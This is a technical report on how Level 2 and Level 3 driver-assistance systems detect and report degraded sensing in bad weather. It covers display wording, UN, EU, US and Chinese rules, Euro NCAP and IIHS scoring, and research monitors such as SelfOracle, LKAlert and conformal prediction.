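Telling the driver why the car is less capable helps most when the driver has time to act on it. A driver who is told to clean the windscreen can restore the camera's view, but can't clear fog. Seppelt and Lee cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more appropriately on an automated aid after learning why it could fail. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites research suggesting that abstract symbols may hide the reason. For example, a displayed heartbeat of 140 shows that something is wrong, but not whether the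 cause is fog, the road markings or traffic.

*From awareness to intent* (Wang, 2026) tested head-up displays with 48 people in a simulator. Showing what the system detected improved drivers' awareness most, while showing its next manoeuvre was better for calibrating trust. A lane-centring display could therefore draw only the line segments that the camera currently detects, along with the car's planned path. If the system misclassified a tar seam as a lane line, an attentive driver could spot the error. Drivers would have to look at the display to check, so this suits a head-up display better than a screen at knee height.

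A manual is a poor place to tell drivers what to do when the radar is blocked, because they won't be reading it in a storm. In an older car manual reproduced by ManualsOnline, one blocked-radar message could mean that heavy rain or snow was interfering with the signal, or that water was swirling up from the road. The advice not to use cruise control in poor visibility appears beside these causes in the manual.

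### The car's behaviour as a message

Drivers also judge what the car can do from how it behaves, and an ordinary adaptive cruise control can mislead them when its radar loses the vehicle ahead. In Seppelt and Lee's simulator, modelled on a 2004 Mercedes system, the car then sped up to its set speed of 89 km/h. Acceleration normally means that the road is clear, so speeding up suggested that the car was more capable just as it became less capable. Holding the current speed until the driver responds would at least avoid giving that impression.

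By slowing down, the car gives the driver a cue they can feel and more time to react. At a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared, it takes about 11 seconds to slow from 110 to 90 km/h. A car drifting at a given angle takes 22% longer to reach the lane line at 90 km/h than at 110 km/h. But drivers behind may not expect the car to slow, and slowing because of a false detection on a clear motorway could be dangerous.

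Leaving a larger gap carries less risk. In 2005, Kumon, Tamatsu and colleagues proposed a cruise control that takes visibility into account (*ACC in consideration of visibility with sensor fusion technology*). They pointed out that drivers tend to keep further back when a lorry blocks their view, whereas cruise control keeps the same distance. Increasing the gap from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds at 110 km/h adds about 31 metres. But if the larger gap is the only signal, the driver may think that the vehicle ahead has sped up, or could come to believe that the car handles bad weather by itself.

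Refusing to engage is much clearer, provided the car gives the reason. It requires no attention later in the drive, and the driver never starts relying on a function that isn't ready. But it can't help when rain begins after lane centring is on, and repeated refusals in good conditions would discourage people from using the function at all.

If the car must stop steering, fading the assistance out gives the driver more time than cutting it. On the motorway bend from the earlier example, with a radius of 2,000 metres and a speed of 113 km/h, a car that stops turning at once crosses the line after 1.9 seconds. Suppose instead that the steering needed for the bend fades evenly over T = 4 seconds. The car then moves sideways by

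x = v²t³ / (6RT)

and covers the 0.9 metres to the line in about 3.5 seconds. This assumes that the car still has a usable estimate of the bend, perhaps from the last good image. A slow fade is also harder to notice, and a driver with no hands on the wheel won't feel it at all. The chime therefore has to come before the fade.

### Rewriting "features may be degraded"

"Driver assistance features may be degraded" doesn't tell drivers which function has a problem or what to do about it. A car with a good enough detector could replace it with two messages:

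| Stage | Text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | "Hold the wheel. Lane centring may lose the lines in this spray." | Soft tone, yellow |
| Warning | "Steer now. Lane centring has lost the lines." | Repeated chime, large red symbol |

Both messages start with the action because drivers' better decisions with Eriksson's arrow suggest that this helps. A driver who reads only the first three words still knows what to do. Already holding the wheel also saves the nearly half a second that drivers in Paula and colleagues' study needed to put their hands back on it.

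"Lane centring" replaces "driver assistance features" so that the driver knows to take over the steering even if the cruise control is still maintaining the gap to the car ahead. Lee and See's account of trust supports this change more than any direct test of wording does.

The caution uses "may" because most cautions will be false, but it specifies which function is in doubt and under what condition. The warning omits "may", although with the detector in the likelihood example, "has lost the lines" would still be wrong for about one seventh of the time it was displayed. That is a reason to keep testing the threshold. The caution and warning have separate tones because of the results for staged sound, and the red symbol becomes more prominent instead of fading.

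When the lines have been clear for several seconds, the car should show "Lane centring available" without a chime and let the driver switch it back on. This helps drivers who are slow to rely on the system again, without interrupting someone who is steering safely.

The wording is untested, and naming the spray is the riskiest part. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze's early alert helped people understand the reason for a takeover, but a camera may not be able to tell spray from worn paint. If it can't, the message should end at "lose the lines", because a driver who reads "spray" on a dry road will have good reason to doubt the next warning.

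## What must cars detect and report under current rules and ratings?

A carmaker could put those two messages in a car today, but no UN, EU or US rule sets how often they must be correct. The strictest requirements cover blocked sensors and Level 3 systems. For a Level 2 car in heavy spray, the main UN regulation requires only that the system "aim to" detect that it has reached its limits.

### Six instruments, two of them not yet binding

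Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars and NHTSA can test them later.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering, including ordinary lane centring. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems that steer and control speed together, and permits functions that Regulation 79 does not. Regulation 171 does not apply to lane centring approved under Regulation 79, even while cruise control is running, unless the maker declares it part of a system covered by Regulation 171. Two cars that feel the same to the driver can therefore be subject to different requirements.

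Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2021/646 covers emergency lane keeping, a brief correction when a car is about to leave its lane.

As of December 2026, cars do not yet have to meet the American or Chinese standards. The US standard on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, applies to light vehicles built from 1 September 2029 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*), and small-volume makers get another year. China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*).

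| | Detecting bad conditions | Telling the driver | Changing behaviour | Testing in rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 79 (lane centring) | No separate duty for weather | Light for active and standby; sound or vibration too if the car crosses a line at its limits | Keep assisting at the limit | No: dry surface, markings in good condition |
| UN 171 (Level 2) | Must aim to detect its limits; must detect sensor blockage | At once when it identifies a limit; earlier if it identifies one ahead | Standby, with a controllable end to assistance | Track and road tests; validation clauses set no rain or snow test |
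| UN 157 (Level 3) | Must detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range | Request to take over | Slow down or hand over; stop if nobody responds | No set rain test; conditions must allow activation |
| EU emergency lane keeping | Failures; no separate duty for weather | Warning light for a failure | None set for rain | No: dry road, visible markings |
| US FMVSS 127 (braking) | Malfunctions, including blocked sensors | Warning light | None set for rain | No: dry road, clear air, clean sensors |
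| China GB 47955-2026 (Level 2) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Chinese row is uncertain because the published descriptions are general. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training. Any of these could include a duty to report degraded sensing, but the headings don't establish one. Either way, the standard will matter because 70% of new Chinese passenger cars have combined driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

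### "Shall" and "shall aim to"

The wording of each requirement in Regulation 171 shows how firm it is. "The system shall" means the system must always do what is described, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" means the system should generally do it, though that may not always be appropriate or achievable. "Shall be designed to" marks a requirement that the authority checks mainly by examining the design.

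The duty to detect system boundaries, meaning the limits within which the maker designed the system to assist, is of the "aim to" kind. Once the system identifies that it has exceeded a boundary, however, it "shall" go into standby and notify the driver immediately. The firm duty to notify thus depends on a softer duty to detect. If a system detects 47% of degraded moments and announces every one, the driver still hears nothing in the other 53%, and the notification clause has been met throughout. (The 47% is the estimate for lane displays in Yang and colleagues' American recordings, which did not test compliance with this regulation.)

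Regulation 171 treats sensor blockage as a failure, which comes under a different clause. Under that clause, an active system "shall be capable of" detecting failures that affect safe operation. The duty to detect slush frozen over the lens is therefore firmer than the duty to detect spray in front of a clean lens, although the camera may lose the lane lines in both cases. Even the firmer clause sets no minimum size for the blocked area and no time limit for detecting it.

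The maker sets the boundaries and must tell the authority which of them the system can detect, and how. If the system can't detect a declared boundary, the maker must justify "to the satisfaction of the Type Approval Authority" why this does not affect safe operation. This is probably the regulation's strongest provision against silent failure, because the maker has to write down what its car cannot detect. Its effect depends on which justifications authorities accept. A maker could argue that the driver is watching the road, and the regulation's introduction gives that argument some support. It says that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times.

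Owners get less information than the authority does. The maker must give them free, plain-language material on the system's boundaries and on what the car does when it exceeds them, but the required topics don't include which boundaries the car can't detect. An owner could learn that heavy rain is a limit without learning that the car may never warn them when they reach it.

Regulation 171 is far more exact about drivers. The car must ask for hands on the wheel after 5 seconds without them, or up to 10 if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must also respond when the driver has looked away for 5 seconds. Overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force. A laboratory can check these limits with a stopwatch or a force gauge. The car must also notify the driver of an approaching boundary with "appropriate lead time", but the regulation gives no figure for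 this.

The rules on attention are also hard to reconcile with a visual display. When the car assesses whether the driver is looking away, it does not count the dashboard as an area relevant to driving. Yet the maker can choose a single signal or a combination, so a notice about a boundary may be visual only. A driver who watches a lane gauge in the instrument panel for 5 seconds, to check how well the camera is working, would be asked to look at the road.

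Only one boundary warning has to combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car must give it, and keep assisting as far as possible, when the system is at its limits, the driver isn't steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking. This is very late, since in Paula and colleagues' simulator experiment a warning a third of a second after the car crossed the line was too late to prompt any driver. The car also has to detect that its tyre is on the line, which rain can prevent.

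Makers must report to the authority at least once a year how often their systems switched themselves off, with separate counts for failures and exceeded boundaries. These counts are useful, but they leave out silent failures, so a low count is easy to misread. If one model switches off 100 times per million kilometres and another 10 times, the second may have better sensors, or it may fail to detect nine out of ten of the conditions that make the first switch off.

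### A warning light for braking

FMVSS 127 is worded more firmly than Regulation 171. Under the eCFR text, the braking system "must continuously detect system malfunctions", including performance loss caused solely by sensor obstructions. It must light a telltale, a warning lamp on the dashboard, when it detects a malfunction or adjusts its own performance so that it will no longer meet the standard.

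Water on the windscreen could count as an obstruction, because the standard refers elsewhere to obstructions on parts of the car in front of the sensors and names the windscreen. On that reading, the RAV4 that hit the dummy car in AAA's spray test would have needed to light its telltale. Fog and spray in the air are less clearly obstructions. The performance requirements apply under the standard's dry test conditions, so a maker could argue that weaker braking in rain does not breach the standard or require a telltale.

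NHTSA's test procedures involve a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and false activation, but none uses a covered sensor. The agency will test at 0 to 40 °C on a dry surface, with all sensors clean and no precipitation, fog or smoke. By day, it will not drive towards or away from a low sun. Cars are legally required to detect an obstruction, but the rule sets no time limit or test for this.

The requirements for the collision warning are measurable. The warning's sound must have a frequency of at least 800 hertz, pulse 6 to 12 times a second and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin noise. Its symbol must be red and close to the driver's line of sight. The clause on blocked sensors, by contrast, does not require a sound.

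The American standard also doesn't cover lane keeping, only braking. A car could correctly light its braking warning light in slush while still showing a green lane icon. The EU rule on emergency lane keeping sets its performance requirements for dry roads with visible markings, and its warning light is for failures. A camera that works but can't see the line in spray may not count as a failure.

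### What changes at Level 3

Duties are stricter at Level 3 because the car, rather than the driver, has to recognise the limits of its design domain. According to the introduction to Regulation 157, as reproduced by MarkLines, the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" and manages all situations, including failures.

The original text of Regulation 157 turns this into duties that an authority can check. The maker must declare how far ahead the sensors can detect, which must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also have strategies to detect weather that shortens this range and to compensate for it, such as slowing down, refusing to start or handing over control. Suppose rain halves the range to 23 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is travelling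 below about 46 km/h, so at higher speeds it would have to slow down or ask the driver to take over.

The regulation lists bad weather and missing lane markings as examples of unplanned events. When the system detects one, it must request a takeover and continue driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Later amendments raised the system's maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The system therefore has to detect rain while its sensors still work well enough to drive through it for that long. A Level 2 system doesn't need this margin, because it can ask the driver to take over at once.

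China makes the same distinction between levels. It has issued a separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*.

### Is the driver a good enough safeguard?

A simple calculation shows why lighter duties at Level 2 can be reasonable. A missed limit leads to trouble only if the driver misses it too, so the chance of trouble each time the system reaches a limit is

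P = P(system misses) × P(driver misses, given that the system did)

Suppose a Level 2 system fails to detect half of the situations that exceed its limits, and the driver fails to catch 2% of those. Both then miss 1% of all such situations. If the person in a Level 3 car is watching a film and catches none, the system can miss only 1% to be equally safe. A sensor that is acceptable in the Level 2 car could therefore be dangerous in the Level 3 car.

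A stricter Level 2 rule could also do harm. With present detectors, a maker might comply by switching off lane centring at the first sign of rain, even on roads where it works well, which would cause many more false alerts. Makers could also write very narrow limits into their documents without improving the cars. Regulation 171 already forbids one kind of needless switch-off. Bad weather may reduce how sharply a system can corner, but the feature may not deactivate for that reason. According to the regulation's introduction, drivers also tend to supervise a system less closely the better it is.

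But the calculation depends almost entirely on the 2%, which is an invented figure. If drivers missed 28%, the share who crashed in the test-track experiments, the chance of trouble would rise from 1% to 14%. Those crashes involved sudden obstacles, so the figure may not apply to lane keeping. But rain can also hide the lane lines from the driver and the camera at the same time, which makes the driver a weaker backup when the camera loses them.

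A driver can also meet every attention requirement in Regulation 171 and still react too late. The drifting car in the motorway example reaches the line in under three seconds, and the driver may have had both hands off the wheel throughout without triggering the first request.

The division between levels is a good way to decide who is responsible, but a weaker reason to leave the quality of detection unmeasured at Level 2. The authority can check how often a car detects heavy spray while the driver remains fully responsible, just as drivers remain responsible for braking in cars whose brakes have passed a test.

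UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish text with the 01 series of amendments, has applied since 26 September 2025. It keeps the three strengths of wording and the statement that a system may not recognise some environmental conditions. In 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft 02 series. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed its changes to driver monitoring but had reservations about the wider scope for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts. He thought these might bring assistance too close to automated driving. If drivers are allowed to do less, the argument that they will catch what the sensors miss gets weaker. A separate proposal of April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend the paragraphs on system boundaries in the original text.

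### What Euro NCAP scores

Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, goes further than the regulations in one respect by having its laboratories cover the sensors and observe the result. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out the test, with the stated aim that a system should not operate "with reduced competency" and that drivers should know why it has become unavailable.

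The laboratory blocks each radar, camera or lidar with a material that stops its signal. For cameras and lidars, it repeats the test with half the field of view covered.

| When the sensor is blocked | What the car must do | Points | Extra for a visual warning within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | Refuse to switch on after a 2-minute drive | 8 | 2 |
| On the move, assistance off | Refuse to switch on after 2 minutes | 4 | 1 |
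| On the move, assistance on | Switch off within 2 minutes | 8 | 2 |

These requirements are measurable but lenient. A car that keeps steering for 119 seconds after losing its camera gets the full 8 points. In that time it would travel about a kilometre at the test's maximum speed of 30 km/h, or 3.6 kilometres at 110 km/h. A radar needs some delay to tell slush from an empty road, but it is less clear why a fully covered camera would need two minutes.

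The scoring rewards cars with a real backup for a blocked sensor. If the maker declares that the blockage causes no loss of performance, the laboratory checks this with a driving test. A car that passes gets 20 points for that sensor, and 5 more if it gives a message, which can come as late as the start of the next drive.

A covered lens is also easy to detect, because the picture disappears. The test does not include harder cases, in which the camera delivers a sharp picture of a reflection on wet asphalt or a tyre track in snow. Passing is therefore good evidence that a car can detect mud on the lens, but weak evidence that it can detect when its camera is misreading worn lane markings on a wet night.

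Another part of the protocol awards points for telling the driver when "unfavourable environmental conditions" or a sensor problem reduce the level of assistance. The car gets 1.25 points if the main status indicator changes and 2.5 if it also makes a sound or a noticeable vibration. Testers look for these changes on the road, where they can do so without unusual manoeuvres. If the car never detects the bad conditions, they have no change to score, and the protocol does not require the laboratory to create rain.

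A car can get 20 points for its continuous status display if the display is in the driver's line of sight, is always on and uses green for assistance. None of these points depend on whether the display is accurate, so a lane icon that stayed green through every stretch of missing lines could still get full marks for the display.

A car could fail every blocked-sensor test and still earn "Very Good", the top assisted driving grade. The grade combines two scores of up to 100 points each, and "Very Good" requires 160 in total. The blocked-sensor tests account for 25, so a car that failed them all and did perfectly elsewhere would have 175. Losing points for the status display may not lower the total at all. Those points belong to Driver Engagement, and the first of the two scores is the lower of Driver Engagement and Vehicle Assistance. If a car has 90 for engagement and 80 for assistance, losing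 the 2.5 points for the sound leaves the first score at 80.

The main change for 2026 links this grade to the star rating that appears in advertisements, though the two remain separate. A car with assisted driving must now get at least half of the points for driver monitoring and half of those for driving collaboration, which is how well the steering yields to the driver. Otherwise it gets no driver monitoring points towards its stars. The condition does not cover the status display or the blocked-sensor tests, so a car can do badly on both without losing stars.

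Under the protocols used until 2025, Euro NCAP's lane support tests took place in dry conditions with no precipitation and more than a kilometre of visibility. According to the contrast law, a marking 40 metres ahead keeps at least 89% of its contrast in such air, compared with 9% when visibility is 50 metres.

### What IIHS scores

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of partial automation in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor and only one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. IIHS scores how the car monitors the driver, how quickly its reminders escalate and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. It also checks whether lane changes and restarts need the driver's consent, whether the driver can steer without switching off the assistance, and whether the system works only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking on.

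All of these criteria test whether the car keeps the driver involved. None awards points for detecting rain or showing an accurate lane icon, and IIHS runs its separate tests of automatic braking on a dry track. A car that monitors its driver closely could therefore get the top rating even if it misinforms the driver about what its camera can detect.

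## What sensing and self-monitoring would honest signalling need?

Euro NCAP can test whether a car reacts to a covered lens, but honest capability signalling is harder. The car has to tell the driver how well it can do its task now, early enough for the driver to act, and someone has to have measured how often those reports are wrong. Carmakers rarely publish these error rates, so most of the evidence on how to do this comes from research systems, some of which have run only in a simulator.

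### Evidence from outside the camera image

A monitor that uses the same image as the lane detector tends to fail when the detector does, so the car needs at least one source of information that rain and snow affect differently.

Honest signalling could start with detecting water on the road, because a thin film can remove most of a flat marking's contrast at night. Mercedes-Benz put a road-wetness sensor in the wheel well of cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. A sensor there can detect water the tyre throws up, even after the rain has stopped and the wipers are off. But it can't detect whether the lines are visible. Textured markings that drain well may still be visible, and a car that switched off lane centring on every wet road would lose it in many places where it works.

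Other sources have gaps too:

| Source | What it can add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging radar, which has many antennas and a finer picture than ordinary radar | Guardrails, kerbs and vehicles in rain or fog | Can't detect paint |
| Thermal camera | People, animals and vehicles in the dark, by their heat | Paint and asphalt are often at nearly the same temperature; windscreen glass blocks the heat radiation, so the camera has to sit outside |
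| Lane-level map with precise positioning | Where the lines should be, even under snow | Roadworks, outdated maps, poor satellite reception |
| Ground-penetrating radar | The car's position, from the pattern of soil, stones and pipes under the road | Someone has to survey each road first; wet ground changes the echoes |

These entries follow from how the sensors work, and don't show how many silent failures any of them would prevent in a production car.

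For lane keeping, a map is the most useful addition because it describes the lane itself. Suppose the camera follows a tar seam 60 centimetres from the real line. The camera's typical error is 10 centimetres, and the map and positioning together have a typical error of 14. The test for disagreement between two sensors gives

z = 0.60 / √(0.10² + 0.14²) ≈ 3.5

which is far too large to be chance in most cases. With ordinary satellite navigation and a typical error of 3 metres, z is only 0.2, and the seam goes unnoticed. Where satellite reception is poor, ground-penetrating radar can provide the position to look up on the map.

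### Finding the lane by the posts beside it

Gamerdinger and colleagues, who used simulated snowy roads to show how badly lane detectors cope with hidden markings, also tried locating the lane without using the markings. German rural roads have white roadside posts about 1 metre high, half a metre outside the edge line. Their method detects the posts by camera or lidar, draws a smooth curve through them on each side, and shifts each curve half a metre inwards to locate the edge lines. The distance between the left and right posts also gives the number of lanes. If the posts are 8 metres apart and a lane is 3.5 metres wide, the road has (8 − 1)/3.5 = 2 lanes.

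The scores below are for placing the lane in three dimensions on fully covered roads, to within 10 centimetres. A perfect score is 1.

| | Trained on summer pictures | Trained on snowy roads | Same, with falling snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best camera lane detector | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Posts, found by camera (YOLOv5) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Posts, found by lidar (PV-RCNN) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

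The camera trained in summer had learned to find white posts against green surroundings, so it found none against snow. Training on snowy roads fixed this, but falling snow undid most of the gain. The lidar's score hardly changed, as it should for a useful independent source.

The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because all the roads were computer-generated and the same lidar method scored only 0.15 on summer roads, which should have been easier. On a separate safety score, the camera lane detectors did slightly better than the lidar (0.98 against 0.91 on covered roads) because they could follow the lane further ahead. The posts stand about 30 metres apart, and often only the next one is detectable. Gamerdinger and colleagues could extend the curve about 10 metres beyond the last post before the errors grew too large. The car therefore has 10 to 40 metres of known lane, depending on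 how close it is to the next post.

This is probably too little to steer by at normal speeds, but it could still expose a false line. If the camera's edge line runs 2 metres from the row of posts instead of half a metre, the camera may be following a tyre track.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

To decide when the driver needs an alert, even a car with an extra sensor needs a monitor that turns the evidence into a prediction. One early approach treats any scene unlike the training data as suspect. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes one such monitor, SelfOracle, which works in four steps.

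1. Engineers record camera pictures during normal driving and train an autoencoder on them. This is a neural network that squeezes each picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from the code.
2. The software measures the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt picture. Familiar scenes come out well and unfamiliar ones badly.
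3. It fits a statistical curve, the gamma distribution, to the errors from normal driving. The engineers choose how many false alarms they will accept, and the curve gives the matching threshold.
4. On the road, it averages the errors over the last few pictures, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm, and gives an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has an average error of 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065.

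Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three self-driving networks on three tracks, at up to 48 km/h. They added darkness, rain, snow and fog, which the networks had not been trained on. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than about 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for one of the two best autoencoders.

| Accepted false alarms | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Alarms that were true |
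|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table gives 4.6% at that setting. The rates apply to stretches of about 3 seconds, so 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. The stricter setting reduces this to two or three an hour, but the monitor then misses almost half of the failures.

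SelfOracle could still predict some failures 6 seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues caution that the simulated weather was designed to worsen gradually, so signs of trouble appeared long before the car failed. There would be much less time to predict a failure caused by a sudden burst of lorry spray.

Later comparisons can make newer monitors look better than they are. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the best version of a monitor built on the image generator Stable Diffusion caught 72% of failures, compared with 55% for SelfOracle at its stricter setting. At its looser setting, SelfOracle caught 76% of the same driving network's failures with a false alarm rate of 13%. One version of the newer monitor caught 70% with a false alarm rate of 16%.

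The new monitor's alarms were also correct more often, up to 66% of the time. The results for one version cover 480 normal stretches of driving and 196 that preceded a failure, a far higher share of failures than in SelfOracle's test. On that mix, about 70% of the alarms from SelfOracle's looser setting would have been correct.

The more basic problem is that unfamiliar conditions are not the same as dangerous ones. Fresh snow on the fields beside a clear road changes most of the camera image but hides no lane markings. A wet night on a road with worn lines may look much like the dry nights in the training data, yet the lane detector can fail there.

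### Predicting that the task will fail

A monitor can instead learn from past failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared this approach with detecting unfamiliar scenes. It tested both on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car from seven cameras, and counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were more than half a metre off on average. The best monitor of unfamiliar scenes scored 0.73 at ranking frames by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that learned from known failures, using the network's internal signals, scored 0.78.

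A simpler monitor did better still, at 0.83. It used only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn, described by 167 numbers such as their confidence, length, smoothness and width. Adding the internal signals brought no measurable improvement. This suggests that someone outside the company could build a monitor from the system's lane output, without access to its inner workings.

It is still a long way from a dependable warning. After the monitor set aside the riskiest 40% of frames, 23% of the rest still had errors above half a metre. Advani and colleagues also left out frames in which none of the drawn lanes matched a real one, and those may be the worst failures. The monitor judges each frame as it comes, so it gives no lead time. (An alternative by Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, can handle pictures in which the detector finds no lane at all. It estimates average performance over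 a stretch of driving, which is more useful for comparing roads than for alerting a driver.)

*Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents LKAlert, the closest match to this report's problem. LKAlert is designed to predict failures of lane keeping in production cars 1 to 3 seconds ahead. Wang and Zhou combined normal driving with examples from OpenLKA in which the car had strayed far from the lane centre or its lane keeping had disengaged.

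Every half second, LKAlert takes a picture from a dashcam. An open lane detector called LaneNet, standing in for the car's own undisclosed software, marks the lines it can find. Wang and Zhou avoided the best available detector because many of the cars dated from 2019 to 2022, and a newer detector would have found lines that the cars could not. A vision-language model then receives the picture, the marked lines and data on the car's motion. It produces text stating whether an alert is needed and why, for example because a sharp curve ahead may carry the car out of its lane.

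On 1,000 test pictures, LKAlert flagged 47% of those from failures and wrongly flagged about 11% of those from normal driving. Of its alerts, 78% were true. (The 47% happens to equal the estimated sensitivity of the lane displays in Yang and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things.)

Almost half of the test pictures came from failures, which inflates the 78%. If 1% of driving led to a failure and the other rates stayed the same, only about 4% of alerts would be true. Some of the failure pictures show trouble that had already begun, so the 47% doesn't measure only advance warning. Wang and Zhou drew the test pictures at random from the same collections as the training pictures, so neighbouring frames from one drive could be in both sets, and performance on new roads might be worse.

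Even a correct alert may come too late. A driver who gets 1 second of notice and needs about half a second to put their hands back on the wheel has little time left. Three seconds would be enough for most of the reactions in the simulator experiments.

A monitor can reduce false alerts by waiting for more evidence. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a dashcam monitor that can stay silent, alert or keep watching with a different selection of frames. The monitor flagged 88% of the dangerous videos in its main test, but fewer than one in five of the seconds in which it alerted fell in the 5 seconds before a dangerous event. The test covered collisions and other traffic hazards rather than weather, and in sudden spray the extra watching would use up time the driver needs.

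### Probabilities that match what happens

A monitor's score is useful to a driver or a carmaker only if its meaning is known. A probability is calibrated when events happen as often as it states. If p̂ is the car's stated probability of holding the lane, calibration requires

P(lane held | p̂ = p) = p

When the car states an 80% chance of holding the lane, it should hold the lane 80% of the time. The alert rule weighs the probability of degradation against the harm from a false alert and from a miss, so a wrong probability can lead to the wrong decision about whether to alert the driver.

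Calibration isn't enough by itself. Like a driver's trust, the probability also needs resolution, so it has to fall when conditions get worse.

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put a guarantee on a model's errors. It works with an existing model, without retraining, and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers measure how far off a lane detector was in 99 test scenes, and the 90th smallest error is 14 centimetres. If the next scene is the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being 14 centimetres or less, and the car can attach that margin to its lane estimate.

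The guarantee depends on the scenes being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new scene in among the old ones would not change the statistics. Weather breaks this assumption, and *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) notes that real data streams usually break it too.

Suppose 95% of the test scenes were dry and 5% were wet nights. The 14-centimetre margin could cover 93% of the dry scenes and only 33% of the wet ones, because

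0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 0.90

The car's 90% is then correct over the whole collection of scenes. But a driver who sets out on a wet night gets an hour of wet scenes, for which the true figure is 33%.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect on a camera system that detects vehicles, people and other objects. They used a conformal method to set the confidence threshold for reporting an object, aiming for the system to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. The system missed 25% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and between 28% and 36% at night with a threshold set on clear days.

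Separate thresholds for each condition restored the 20% limit, but only because the system reported almost anything that might be an object. In one collection of bad-weather pictures, it produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per picture. At night, in a second collection, it produced between 43 and 117 per picture, which no driver-assistance function could act on.

Rare weather causes a further difficulty. With n calibration pictures and a limit α, the method requires

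n/(n + 1) × (average miss rate in calibration) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 pictures and a limit of 20%, the average miss rate in calibration can be up to about 19.2%. With 4 pictures it must be zero, and with 3 no threshold qualifies. A carmaker with few recordings of freezing slush can't get a useful guarantee for that condition.

The car also has to know which threshold to use. Taylor and colleagues found that software estimating the weather from the camera alone failed to isolate fog. A wetness sensor or a second type of sensor could help even if it can't locate the lane. Their results concern objects, and the numbers are unlikely to be the same for lane lines, but the same assumption fails in both cases.

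The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes two repairs. Robust methods widen the margin to allow for a limited change in conditions. Weighted methods give more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the present one, assuming that a given kind of scene still produces the same kind of error. Weighting could correct for a driver who drives at night more than the test fleet did, but not for a kind of reflection the fleet never recorded, because there is no such scene to weight.

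### How many seconds of lane are left?

A measure in metres or seconds is closer to the driving task than a probability. A driver can't tell from a probability of 80% how soon they may have to steer.

Suppose spray suddenly blots out the camera's view. The last good picture still shows L metres of lane, and the car can follow that stretch from memory by tracking its own motion. At a speed v, the remembered lane runs out after L/v seconds. If the driver needs a warning T seconds before that point, and the car gives it at once, then

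v ≤ L / T

With 60 metres of visible lane and a warning time of 5 seconds, the limit is 12 metres per second, or about 43 km/h. The table gives the highest speed for other combinations.

| Visible lane | 2 s of warning | 3 s of warning | 5 s of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 36 km/h | 24 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 40 m | 72 km/h | 48 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 60 m | 108 km/h | 72 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 100 m | 180 km/h | 120 km/h | 72 km/h |
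| 150 m | 270 km/h | 180 km/h | 108 km/h |

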